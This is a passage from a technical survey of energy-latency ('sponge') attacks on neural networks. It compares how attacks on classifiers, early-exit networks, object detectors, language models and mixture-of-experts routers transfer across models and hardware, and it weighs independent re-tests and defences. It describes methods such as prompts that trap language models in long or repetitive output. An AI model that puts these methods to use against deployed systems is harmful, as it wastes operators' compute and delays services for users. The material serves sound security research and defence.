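Müller and Quiring considered an attacker who can't query the target at all. They made nearly uniform images for each of seven ImageNet classifiers, ran them on the other six and found that the images produced fewer zero activations there too. This transfer is not very impressive, because the images were hardly specific to any network. Müller and Quiring adjusted only the average pixel value for each classifier, and that value had very little effect.

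Ordinary photographs gave a more informative result. Müller and Quiring ranked the ImageNet validation images by how few zero activations they produced and compared the rankings across classifiers. The average rank correlation was 0.636, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of image pairs that two classifiers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means that two classifiers agreed on about 82 percent of pairs on average. An attacker could therefore use a free public model to pick photographs that require a lot of computation and expect most of them to do the same on other classifiers.

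Müller and Quiring tested the transfer of their own two attacks, not of the images produced by the older genetic and gradient methods.

### Do shared building blocks explain it?

Müller and Quiring expected their uniform images to transfer because all seven classifiers repeat the same sequence of batch normalisation and ReLU. That sequence isn't necessary for every sparsity attack to transfer, since Krithivasan and colleagues' attack also removed zeros in three unknown CIFAR-10 networks whose listed layers include no batch normalisation. They made their images by a different method, however, so batch normalisation may still matter for uniform images.

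The sequence isn't sufficient either, since MobileNet-V2 has it and nearly uniform images slightly lowered its energy use in the survey's CIFAR-10 tests. The effect depends on the thresholds a network learns in training. All seven of Müller and Quiring's classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so their similar behaviour could come from the shared data as much as from the shared design. Training one design on several datasets, and several designs on one dataset, would separate these explanations.

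All the networks in both studies use ReLU and convolution. ReLU produces the zeros that a sparsity attack removes, so the attack may not work on a network without it. But this doesn't explain why an image made for one ReLU network should work on another.

Object detectors provide the strongest evidence that shared building blocks don't explain transfer in general. Chen and colleagues describe the YOLOv5 models as one architecture in several widths and depths, and all of them use NMS, but Overload images made for one YOLOv5 model didn't slow the others.

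The difference may come from how precisely each attack has to work. A sparsity attack gains a little from every extra active neuron, so an image that suits the target imperfectly still has some effect. But if an image raises thousands of boxes to just under a detector's confidence threshold, NMS has no more work than before. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### Images for adaptive networks

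Hong and colleagues tested how well DeepSloth transfers between two early-exit networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. Images made on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63. By the conversion used earlier, this multiplies computation by about 1.6, compared with 4.3 for a direct attack, so only 18 percent of the effect transferred. Images made on VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.87, which multiplies computation by 1.2 instead of 8.5. Random noise alone could lower a network's efficacy by about 3 percent, so DeepSloth may have had no more effect than noise in this direction.

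The images reduced accuracy more than they increased computation. MSDNet's accuracy fell from 85 to 73 percent, but it used its early exits almost as often as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an attacker should use an effective early-exit network as the surrogate. One pair of networks is limited evidence for this, but the suggestion fits Krithivasan and colleagues' finding that the choice of surrogate matters.

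Another experiment used VGG-16 as both surrogate and target but gave the attacker only part of the training data. The factors below use the same conversion.

| Share of training data known to the attacker | VGG-16's efficacy under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| All (apparently) | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| Direct attack on the target | 0.01 | 4.3 |

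Hong and colleagues report 0.43 without saying what share of the training data the surrogate used, but it was most likely the full set. If so, an attacker who knows the design and all the data, but not the exact weights, still loses more than half of the effect. However, a surrogate trained on only a quarter of the data outperformed the MSDNet surrogate, which was trained on all of it.

DeepSloth's partial success on SkipNet, described earlier, was proportionally greater than its success on VGG-16. Images crafted against MSDNet cancelled about 36 percent of the computation that SkipNet normally saves by skipping layers, but only about 18 percent of what VGG-16 saves by exiting early, as MSDNet does. Networks that share a mechanism are therefore not always the easiest targets for transfer.

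For neural ODEs, Haque and colleagues report that AntiNODE inputs transferred across several solvers and several architectures, and conclude that a black-box attack is feasible. Transfer between solvers is less demanding because solvers that calculate each step differently can still be following the same learned equation, and an input that makes the equation hard to follow is likely to slow all of them. Different architectures learn different equations, so transfer between them is better evidence that a black-box attack could succeed.

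### Phantom objects and training on several detectors

Chen and colleagues suggest that Overload failed to transfer because of the feature pyramid network, the part of a detector that combines coarse and fine views of the image. The models may combine these views too differently for the attack to work across them. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A later independent re-test also found no transfer between YOLO models.

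They then tried an ensemble, making each image on several models at once. At every step, the search took its direction from one model or from the average of all of them. An ensemble of YOLOv3 and the small YOLOv5 model produced images that made both detectors report large numbers of phantom objects.

Chen and colleagues call this attack slightly weaker than one on a single model. That is true of the number of candidate boxes, which fell from about 24,000 to 22,800 on the median YOLOv5 image. But the median running time fell much more, from 218 to 133 milliseconds, which lowers the amplification factor from about 13 to 8. The square law predicts that running time would fall by only about 10 percent, so most of the difference must have another cause. Running times on this board also varied a lot between images with similar numbers of boxes, so it's hard to say how much the second model weakened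 the attack.

Chen and colleagues ran the ensemble's images only on detectors in the ensemble. Their experiment therefore shows that one image can attack two known models, but it doesn't test whether the image would work on an unknown one.

Phantom Sponges tested patterns on detectors they were not trained on. A pattern trained on the small YOLOv5 model sent 19,200 boxes to NMS on that model, but only 10 on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4. It hid most of the real objects from those two detectors without slowing them. The table gives the NMS time for patterns trained on one, two or three detectors.

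| Detectors used to make the pattern | NMS time on YOLOv5 | NMS time on YOLOv4 | NMS time on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 37.1 ms | 2.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 | 23.5 ms | 15.1 ms | 2.2 ms |
| YOLOv5, YOLOv4 and YOLOv3 | 20.2 ms | 16.6 ms | 23.2 ms |

(The published caption gives YOLOv4 and YOLOv3 as the pair, but the results only make sense if the second detector was YOLOv5.)

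The pattern made on two detectors had no effect on the third. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of several detectors the victim uses, but must have included it when making the pattern. Covering more detectors also weakened the attack on YOLOv5. NMS took 2.2 milliseconds there without an attack, and adding two detectors reduced the slowdown from a factor of 17 to a factor of 9. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between potency and generality, because the attack, the test images and the hardware stayed the same. However, the trade-off occurs within one specialised attack, whereas the survey's claim is about different kinds of attack.

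Other ways of creating phantom objects may transfer better between networks. Gu and colleagues describe Steal Now and Attack Later, in which the attacker first collects reusable image fragments that detectors mistake for objects, then combines them into new images. The attack produced phantom objects on several common detectors without knowledge of the target model. This result doesn't by itself establish how much the objects slowed the detectors.

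In 2025, Sistla, Wen and colleagues claimed a different kind of transfer in *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*. Their attack corrupts a few of the detector's weights in memory and leaves the image unchanged. They used YOLOv3 to find which kinds of weights to corrupt, then applied the same pattern to other YOLO versions without a new search. Latency rose by a factor of 2 to 13, compared with 4 to 33 when they optimised the attack for each detector.

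This reuses a method, since the attacker still has to tamper with each new target. It also took more corrupted bits than the optimised attack. The factors are large partly because the unattacked latencies were only 0.6 to 3.5 milliseconds. Sistla and colleagues believe the approach extends to other detectors with NMS, but concede that direct transfer beyond YOLO may not be feasible and that an attacker would have to adapt the attack by hand.

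### Prompts that make models write more

Engorgio's prompts made language models write 2 to 13 times as much as normal when the attacker had the model's weights. According to Gu and colleagues, prompts made on a base model still produced outputs 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal length on versions that others had fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and continues training on new data, so these versions were about the easiest targets one could choose. Even so, most of the potency at the upper end of the range disappeared.

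The result is still useful to an attacker. Many companies build services on open base models, and an attacker who guesses the right one doesn't need the company's own version.

LoopLLM, which traps a model in repetition, seems to transfer more widely. Its attackers search for a prompt on several models at once and align the prompt's tokens between them. Language models may split the same text into different tokens, so a sequence that works on one model may not exist on another, a problem that doesn't arise with images. Gu and colleagues report that this approach improved transfer by roughly 40 percent, including to the commercial models DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A 40 percent improvement could be an increase in success from 10 to 14 percent or from 50 to 70 percent, so the figure supports the use of ensembles but doesn't show how potent the transferred prompts were.

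A repetitive loop that starts on another model can run to that model's output limit, so transfer would tend to be all or nothing for each prompt, and the average slowdown would depend mainly on how many prompts succeed. DeepSloth can instead cause a partial slowdown by pushing an image past some of the exits. $P$ is therefore more informative about a looping attack than about DeepSloth.

*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that read images as well as text. It tests whether the attack transfers to other architectures, both open and commercial, and whether its pool of statistical weights carries over to other models. An attacker who reuses these weights has less to prepare for each new model but still makes a new input, so this is somewhere between transferring an input and reusing a method.

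### The results side by side

The direct factor in the table comes from an attack made on the target unless the cell names another model. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The last four rows list combinations that none of these studies tested.

| Attack and measure | Made on | Run on | Direct factor | Factor after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving sparsity attack, latency | Related classifier | Four classifiers | 1.37–1.59 | 1.24–1.5 |
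| Nearly uniform images, share of non-zero values | Each of seven classifiers | The other six | 1.10–1.20 | Some increase |
| DeepSloth, operations | MSDNet | VGG-16 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| DeepSloth, operations | VGG-16 | MSDNet | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSloth, operations | VGG-16 with other weights | VGG-16 | 4.3 | 1.5–2.5 |
| DeepSloth, operations | MSDNet | SkipNet | Not applicable | 1.4 |
| AntiNODE, latency | Neural ODE | Other solvers and architectures | 4.35 (on the original model) | Some increase |
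| Overload, latency | YOLOv5 model | Other YOLOv5 models | 11–13 | No transfer |
| Phantom Sponges, NMS time | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 | 17 (on YOLOv5) | No transfer |
| Bit flips, latency | YOLOv3 | Other YOLO versions | 4–33 | 2–13 (method reused) |
| Engorgio, output length | Base language model | Fine-tuned versions | 2–13 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Sparsity images | Classifier | Adaptive network | – | Untested |
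| Sparsity images | Classifier | Object detector | – | Untested |
| Phantom Sponges or Overload | YOLO | Detector of another family | – | Untested |
| DeepSloth | Early-exit network | Token-dropping transformer | – | Untested |

After transfer, the known factors for specialised attacks fall to between 1 and 2.5, except for the reused bit-flip method. The sparsity attack's factor of 1.24 to 1.5 lies within that range. An outsider who relies on a finished input therefore loses much of the advantage that specialised attacks have in white-box tests. This supports the survey's view that specialised attacks work in fewer places, but also means that their greater potency depends on access to the target.

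The comparison favors sparsity attacks, because the networks Krithivasan and colleagues tested had far more zeros to remove than the survey's ResNet-18, whose ceiling is only 1.15.

### Generality without a finished input

An attacker can try to predict how much energy the target uses on each input, instead of imitating how it classifies. EREBA, which its developers present as the first black-box method for testing the energy use of adaptive networks, trains an estimator to do this, then uses it to create inputs that trigger as much computation as possible. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the target saves energy by exiting early or by skipping layers, as long as the estimator captures the effect on energy use.

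Gu and colleagues report that EREBA increased energy use by up to 2,000 percent, a factor of 21. That would make it both potent and fairly general, a combination described in the survey as hard if not impossible to achieve. But a factor of 21 is possible only if the network uses less than 5 percent of its maximum energy on the normal input. Even the most efficient early-exit network tested with DeepSloth, a MobileNet with exits set to accept a larger loss of accuracy, used about 8 percent of its full computation on normal CIFAR-10 images. The factor of 21 is also a maximum, so the typical factor could be far lower. The attacker also needs some way to learn how much energy the target uses on different inputs, which an outsider may not have.

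Attackers can also search with queries instead of using a surrogate when the target generates text. VLMInferSlow does this against image-description models, without using their weights. Gu and colleagues report that it lengthened output by up to 128 percent, a factor of 2.3. Verbose Images, which uses the weights, lengthened output by average factors of about 8. The two attacks ran on different sets of models, so the gap only roughly indicates how much an attacker loses without the weights.

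Rathnasuriya and Yang sought a general formulation of the attack. Their framework treats early exits, token pruning and expert routing as cases of one problem, in which the attacker seeks a small change to the input that makes the system do as much computation as possible. Gu and colleagues report overheads of 2 to 8 times across the three mechanisms, well above the sparsity results and similar to those from attacks on a single mechanism.

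The framework weakens the survey's claim if generality means that a method can be reused. An attacker can pursue the same overall goal against different mechanisms but has to turn it into a separate objective for each. The reported overheads don't show that an image made to keep tokens from being dropped would also overload an expert router.

SAME is a narrower example. It used one method to slow early-exit versions of four related language models, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, by a factor of up to 5, so being reusable evidently didn't make the method weak.

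An attack can also lose nearly all its effect when the attacker knows less about the target and still be potent, if the effect with full access is large enough. AESOP attacks pipelines in which one model's output decides how much work later models receive. Gu and colleagues report that it raised latency by a factor of up to 419 with white-box access and up to 17 in a grey-box setting. If those maxima came from the same pipeline, the grey-box attack kept only about 4 percent of the white-box effect. A factor of 17 is still more than ten times the highest latency factor that Krithivasan and colleagues' sparsity attack reached with full access.

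## Evidence from different hardware

An attack can also lose its effect on different hardware, even if the network stays the same. Researchers can test whether an attack carries over by running the same image or poisoned model on several devices. If they create a new attack for each device, they show only that the method is reusable. Some researchers count the operations an attack causes and calculate how much time or energy a given chip would need for them, without using the chip. Most results on sparsity attacks are calculated this way.

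### How a chip skips zeros

A zero-skipping accelerator can store each non-zero value with its position. If a layer passes on the values 0, 0, 3, 0 and 5, the chip records a 3 in third place and a 5 in fifth. It uses the positions to fetch the two matching weights, then does two multiplications instead of five. A simpler design leaves the multiplier idle for one step for each zero. This saves energy but no time, so a sparsity attack on such a chip could drain a battery without adding any delay.

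Skipping operations that involve a zero saves less time than the number of zeros suggests. Cinà and colleagues cite measurements for Cnvlutin, the research accelerator that Krithivasan and colleagues simulated. On average, 44 percent of the operations in the networks studied involved a zero, which would allow a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8, but Cnvlutin achieved 1.37. One reason for such a gap is that units working in parallel have to wait for the one with the most non-zero values. An attack can at most cancel the speed-up, so on average it could increase latency by a factor of no more than 1.37.

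Graphics processors get their speed from groups of small units that perform the same step on regular blocks of numbers, so ordinary code for them doesn't skip scattered zeros. If one unit skipped a zero, the others would still have to finish, and checking for zeros would take time too. The saving from skipping zeros therefore depends on the software as well as the chip, as Gu and colleagues point out.

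General-purpose processors can be modified to skip zeros, but they gain less from it than specialized accelerators do. Krithivasan and colleagues also tested their attack on a simulation of SparCE, a processor design with extra circuitry for skipping zeros. Latency rose by factors of 1.04 to 1.14, compared with 1.12 to 1.59 on Cnvlutin. A processor also spends time on loop counters and memory addresses, whether or not the values are zero.

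This experiment shows that the method works on two simulated chip designs. It doesn't establish that one image would slow both, because the attack gives more weight to the layers that take longest on the target chip and so may have produced a different image for each design.

### What a simulator counts and leaves out

Graphics processors mostly don't show the effect, so researchers estimate it with simulators. Cinà and colleagues used the one that Shumailov and colleagues had built, which reports an energy ratio:

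$$r = \frac{\text{energy with zero-skipping}}{\text{energy without zero-skipping}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that skipping saves nothing, and dividing the ratio under attack by the normal ratio gives the amplification factor.

The factor of 1.57 mentioned earlier comes from Cinà and colleagues' test of VGG16 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Sponge poisoning raised the ratio from 0.627 to 0.984. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, the largest possible factor was 1/0.627, or 1.59. The poisoned network was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

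However, the normal ratio can vary a lot between studies. Cinà and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 had a ratio of 0.749 on CIFAR-10, and poisoning raised its energy use by a factor of up to 1.23, which exceeds the ceiling of 1.15 for Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' ResNet-18 on the same dataset. The difference probably comes from how the two groups trained their networks or set up the estimate. An attacker who knows only the network's design and the dataset can't tell how much an attack could raise energy use.

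A ratio that never exceeds 1 also leaves out the overhead of skipping zeros. If a chip stores each non-zero value in 16 bits and its position in another 4, the list of non-zero values takes less memory than the plain format only when more than a fifth of the values are zero. An attack that removed nearly all zeros could make such a chip use more memory than one that doesn't skip them.

The simulator also leaves out the rest of the device. A phone uses energy for its screen and other processors, so the attack accounts for a smaller share of the total. But a device slows down when it overheats, so extra energy use can cause a delay that an operation count would not show.

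### Which commercial chips skip zeros in activations

A sparsity attack works only if the chip skips zeros in the activations, the values that pass between layers. Many chips instead exploit zeros in the weights, which engineers often create by setting unimportant weights to zero before they release a model. Those zeros are the same for every input, so no image can remove the speed-up they provide. For example, the neural processor in Samsung's Exynos 9820 phone chip speeds up from 2.1 to 6.9 trillion operations per second when three quarters of the weights are zero, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*.

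Nvidia's newest data-centre processor, Rubin, exploits zeros in activations. *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026) describes a "structured 2:4" format, which keeps at most two of every four values. The chip first calculates attention scores (how strongly each token draws on each other token) in full, then compresses them into this format, so later steps handle half as many scores. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that the chip can skip near-zero values in other parts of a transformer, and that operators have to switch the feature on. Operators have a reason to do so, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists the chip's top speed of 50 petaflops as "with sparsity".

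The fixed format should protect Rubin from the attacks described so far. If an attacker changes the values 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 to four values of 0.9, the chip still keeps only two of them and does the same amount of work. The attack would be more likely to make the answer wrong, because the chip would discard values that matter. It could still cause a slowdown if the operator's software switched back to full computation for such inputs.

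Neither chip is therefore a suitable target for a sparsity attack, which needs hardware that skips individual zero activations and so does more work when there are fewer of them. Two chips are too few to rule out that other makers sell such hardware. But the survey's claim that sparsity attacks are widely applicable depends on such hardware being common, and these examples don't support that.

### Poisoned models on phones

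The 2023 phone study comes closest to testing one finished sparsity attack on several real devices. The researchers poisoned MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, small classifiers designed for phones, and used the simulator to choose promising versions. They then ran clean and poisoned models on phones with either of two Qualcomm chips, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 or the older Snapdragon 845. An app classified the CIFAR-10 test images 100 times in a row, with the phone in flight mode and its screen dimmed.

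On the newer chip, the clean MobileNetV3 used 16 percent of the battery, and the most strongly poisoned version used 21 percent. The researchers also recorded current and voltage through Android. The table compares the other readings with an estimate of energy use, which is average power multiplied by running time. Each number in the table is the poisoned model's value divided by the clean model's. Power and time exclude the first ten passes, which the researchers recorded separately because the phones slowed down as they heated up.

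| Chip and model | Battery display | Average power | Running time | Power × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Snapdragon 845, MobileNetV3 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Snapdragon 845, MobileNetV2 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

The battery display suggests that the attack had a sizeable effect on the newer chip, but the power readings suggest that it had almost none. The poisoned MobileNetV3 drew 12 percent more power but finished 9 percent sooner, so it used only about 2 percent more energy. The two measurements differ even without an attack. For the clean MobileNetV3, the current and running time imply that the phone used about 23 percent of its battery, but the display showed 16 percent.

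The researchers conclude that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable, but they concede that they can't draw a firm conclusion from the Snapdragon 845 results. The evidence from the newer chip isn't much stronger, because they give only one result for each setting and don't show that either Snapdragon chip skips zero activations. Their example of a phone chip that does is the Exynos, which they did not test.

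### Sensors and reconfigurable chips

In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned networks that use a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. They had small battery-powered devices in mind, but ran the experiment on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card. Energy use and latency rose with the share of poisoned training data. The paper shows the increases in graphs but does not state an overall factor.

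The measurements are too imprecise to establish how large the effect was. Some energy readings fell to almost zero, apparently because the software couldn't register such small amounts. Hasan and colleagues describe the energy differences as "marginal" and note that the clean model's readings varied between runs. They attribute the increase to the loss of zeros, but ordinary code on a graphics card wouldn't save time or energy by skipping zeros.

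They also tested pruning, which removes unimportant weights or whole neurons after training, as a defence. Removing 10 percent of the neurons cut energy use and latency significantly at similar accuracy, while heavier pruning reduced accuracy. But the clean networks also used less energy after pruning. If pruning lowers the energy use of a clean and a poisoned network by the same percentage, the device's battery lasts longer but the amplification factor doesn't change.

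In *EvoWeight*, Akram, Meyers and colleagues (2025) extended sponge poisoning to FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They studied federated learning, in which several participants train a model together without pooling their data, so one dishonest participant can influence the model that everyone uses. Meyers's research poster, *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, lists the attack under evolutionary algorithms, the family of search methods that also produced the first sponge examples. FPGAs may be vulnerable even without zero-skipping because their power use depends on the data they process, which Meyers (2026) studied in a doctoral thesis. An attacker could therefore look for data that draws more power without increasing the number of operations.

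### Spiking networks

Spiking networks depend on zeros more than ordinary networks do. Their neurons exchange brief pulses, or spikes, and stay silent the rest of the time. On a chip built for them, such as Intel's Loihi-1, a spike triggers one "synaptic operation" for each connection leaving the neuron, while a silent neuron triggers none. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026) estimates the energy for an input $x$ as

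$$E(x) = 23.6\ \text{pJ} \times \sum_{n} c_n\, s_n(x)$$

where $s_n$ is the number of spikes from neuron $n$ and $c_n$ is the number of its outgoing connections. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

The study compares two white-box attacks on three networks. The first computes a separate change for each input, using a search that pushes every neuron to fire at every time step while preserving the network's answer. The second computes a single mask from 100 to 200 training examples and applies it to every later input, adding or deleting sensor events at the same positions. A fixed light in a camera's view or a compromised sensor driver could have a similar effect.

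| Network's task | Synaptic operations, separate changes | Answers preserved | Synaptic operations, one mask | Answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 | 99% | 1.19 | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 | 99.9% | 1.24 | 73% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60 | 98% | 1.09 | 89% |

The mask kept a little under 40 percent of the extra work on both digit tasks and about 6 percent on gestures. This is a trade-off between potency and generality within one study that held the networks and test data constant, but the generality is across inputs to a single network, not across networks or chips. The comparison overstates the potency lost by using one mask, because the masks changed fewer positions. On spoken digits, the mask changed 304 positions, while the separate changes averaged 2,167.

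Counting only spikes would have given different factors. On handwritten digits, the separate changes multiplied the number of spikes by 1.87 but synaptic operations by only 1.50, because the extra spikes came disproportionately from neurons with few outgoing connections.

The energy figures are calculations for Loihi-1, not measurements on the chip. The formula assigns the same energy to every operation, so energy use necessarily rises by the same factor as the number of operations. Any energy the chip uses for other purposes would lower the energy factor.

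The added energy is small in absolute terms. On the gesture network, the mask adds an estimated 0.8 millijoules per input. At one input per second, that is about 70 joules a day, or 7 watt-hours a year, which is less than half the battery capacity of the newer phone in the 2023 study. A tiny sensor that has to run for years on one battery could still be at risk, especially if it processes many inputs per second.

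### Experts on several processors

Many specialised attacks depend less on the hardware. For example, researchers have measured NMTSloth's effect on both CPUs and GPUs, and others have timed NMS on seven platforms. Attacks on mixture-of-experts models are an exception because their effect depends on how the operator distributes the model.

In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that highly repetitive text makes the router, which chooses the experts for each token, send nearly all tokens to the same few experts. If those experts share a processor, the other processors finish early and wait for it. The attack doesn't require the model's weights or any knowledge of its router.

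Suppose that the model uses $k$ experts per token and runs on $D$ processors with $E_d$ experts each. If the load is even, each processor handles $k/D$ expert calculations per token. In the worst case, one processor handles as many of the $k$ as it has experts for. The ceiling on the busiest processor's load is therefore

$$A_{\max} = \frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k/D}$$

With a single processor, $D$ and the ceiling are both 1, because every expert is on that processor and no imbalance can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so its ceiling rises from 2 on two processors to 16 on 32 processors.

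Huang and colleagues measured the time to first token, the delay before the model begins to answer, on Nvidia A800 processors. The factors below are for batches containing only attack prompts.

| Model | 2 processors | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.23 | 1.75 | 2.48 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 2.15 |

The attack doesn't adapt its prompts to the number of processors, so this is close to testing the same input on different hardware. But only the arrangement of the processors changed, not their type. The highest factor for Mixtral is lower than the 3.06 that Gu and colleagues quote. Their number matches one that Huang and colleagues obtained from a commercial service rather than from these tests.

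The factors remain well below the ceilings partly because the attacker can't choose which experts the text will overload or where the operator has put them. Mixtral's ceiling is 4 on four processors, as it was on eight in the earlier example. On eight processors, each expert has its own, so the load reaches the ceiling whichever two experts the text overloads. On four, each processor holds two experts, and the load reaches the ceiling only if the two overloaded experts share a processor. Two experts picked at random do so one time in seven. Otherwise, the busiest processor has twice its normal load.

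Operators can use the same arithmetic for defence, by placing the experts that attract repetitive text on different processors. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, this reduced their measure of imbalance by 36.7 percent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 processors. This placement doesn't help a model such as Llama 4 Scout, which uses one expert per token, because all the tokens can still go to a single processor. Using fewer processors would reduce the risk, but operators spread large models out for efficiency. DeepSeek, for instance, uses groups of 32 processors to process prompts for DeepSeek-V3.

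## Independent re-tests and whole-system measurements

Most amplification factors so far come from the researchers who designed the attack, who usually timed only the stage it was meant to slow. Re-tests by other teams have mostly found smaller effects. Measurements on whole systems range from almost no delay to a thousandfold increase in operations, depending mainly on how much work the system does after the attacked stage.

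### Four attacks on NMS, tested again

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) re-tested the four attacks on NMS for which they had public code: Overload, Phantom Sponges, Schoof and colleagues' variant of Phantom Sponges, and Daedalus, an older attack that shrinks phantom boxes so that NMS can't remove them. Their framework, EVADE, checks whether an attack still works when the set-up changes. They used 15 YOLO models, three datasets and three export formats, which are file formats for passing a trained network to the software that runs it. They generated 114 sets of attacked images.

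The attacks did not transfer to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version. The fixed patterns of Phantom Sponges and its variant also failed when the dataset changed, including from one set of driving images to another. But all four attacks still worked when the export format changed, and Overload also worked on models that store each number in 8 bits. An attacker therefore needs to know the victim's exact model but not its export format.

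The conclusion about hardware rests partly on a calculation, because Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every device. They timed NMS on seven platforms with made-up boxes and calculated how many boxes would exceed the time limits of various applications, which range from 100 to 500 milliseconds. They compared that number with the most boxes each detector can propose. On graphics processors, no detector could propose enough to exceed the limits. When NMS ran on an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 could propose enough boxes to cause a two-second delay, while YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds.

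This conclusion is based on the ceiling, so it would hold even for a better attack on NMS, but it depends on the deadline. For example, Shapira and colleagues' attack caused enough delay to miss a 33-millisecond deadline but not a 100-millisecond one.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Overload's median of 218 milliseconds on the Jetson NX, which has its own graphics processor. The re-test probably used faster boards or faster NMS software. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that NMS attacks in their current form are "just fantasy", but in their abstract they limit the finding of little practical impact to the conditions they tested.

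### Counting boxes before and after NMS

The re-test also covered three defences, which Monteuuis and colleagues judged by the number of boxes remaining after NMS. Without a defence, the four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes on the smallest YOLOv8 model. PDM-Pure, which cleans up images with an image generator, reduced this to five, the same as for normal images. Ordinary JPEG compression also reduced it to five for three of the attacks, but left 55 boxes under Overload. On a YOLOv12 model, JPEG compression left 64 boxes under Daedalus. The third defence lowered the output cap from 300 detections to 10, which left six to eight boxes.

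In their 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues object that the last result does not show how long NMS took, because the standard software applies its output cap only after the comparisons. If 8,000 boxes enter NMS and none overlap, it makes about 32 million comparisons whether the cap is 300 or 10. Lowering the cap therefore reduces the number of boxes returned even if NMS takes as long as before.

An admission cap that passed only the 1,000 most confident boxes to NMS would reduce the number of comparisons to about 500,000, a sixty-fourth of the original. However, phantom objects with high confidence could push real ones out of the 1,000. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack with different admission caps.

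The same distinction partly answers another criticism of the original attacks. Their designers set the output cap to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications. That setting can't have slowed NMS itself, but it could have increased the work of later stages.

Lowering the output cap protects the next stage, at least within a single frame. But Monteuuis and colleagues chose a cap of 10 to match the largest number of objects in a single picture from COCO, a general photograph collection, and a busy street contains more. Some software also has a time limit, after which it abandons the remaining images in a batch. This limits the delay, but the victim gets no result for those images.

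The evidence for PDM-Pure and JPEG compression is better, because both act before the detector sees the image and so probably reduce the number of boxes entering NMS as well. Neither was tested against an attacker who had prepared for it. In a separate test on a system that sends difficult images from a device to the cloud, attackers who accounted for the defence defeated all twelve simple image treatments, including JPEG compression.

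### Smaller slowdowns on newer detectors

In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi compared their own attack, Groundswell, with three others under the same limit on changes to the image. They used driving photographs and an Nvidia RTX 3090 desktop graphics card. The table gives the factor by which each attack multiplied total latency, calculated from their measurements. The first two rows use the versions that do the least to preserve real detections.

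| Attack | YOLOv5s | YOLOv8s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Overload | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| DetStorm | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Groundswell, least conspicuous version | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of attack. The first four attacks sent between 15,400 and 19,800 boxes to NMS on YOLOv5s, but only 5,700 to 7,800 on the two newer models, which propose far fewer boxes to begin with. Under Groundswell, NMS took 30.7 milliseconds on YOLOv5s and 5.2 on YOLOv8s. Even an attacker with full access to the detector can't make up that difference through better optimisation.

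On the newer detectors, these specialised attacks are no more potent than some sparsity attacks. Their factors of 1.3 to 1.5 fall within the range of 1.12 to 1.59 by which Krithivasan and colleagues' sparsity attack increased latency on a simulated zero-skipping chip. The comparison is rough because the machines and networks differ, but much of the large advantage of NMS attacks in early tests came from YOLOv5 and slow hardware.

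Xia and colleagues take 30 milliseconds as the deadline for highly automated driving. All four strong attacks pushed YOLOv5s past it, but the newer models stayed well under it, with a longest average of 20.9 milliseconds. All three models met the deadline under the least conspicuous version of Groundswell. Gu and colleagues point out that the deadline depends on a car's speed, braking distance and control software as well as its level of automation. Xia and colleagues suggest putting the pattern on the camera lens as a sticker or projecting it in front of the car, but they tested only digital images.

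### Projecting phantom objects onto a scene

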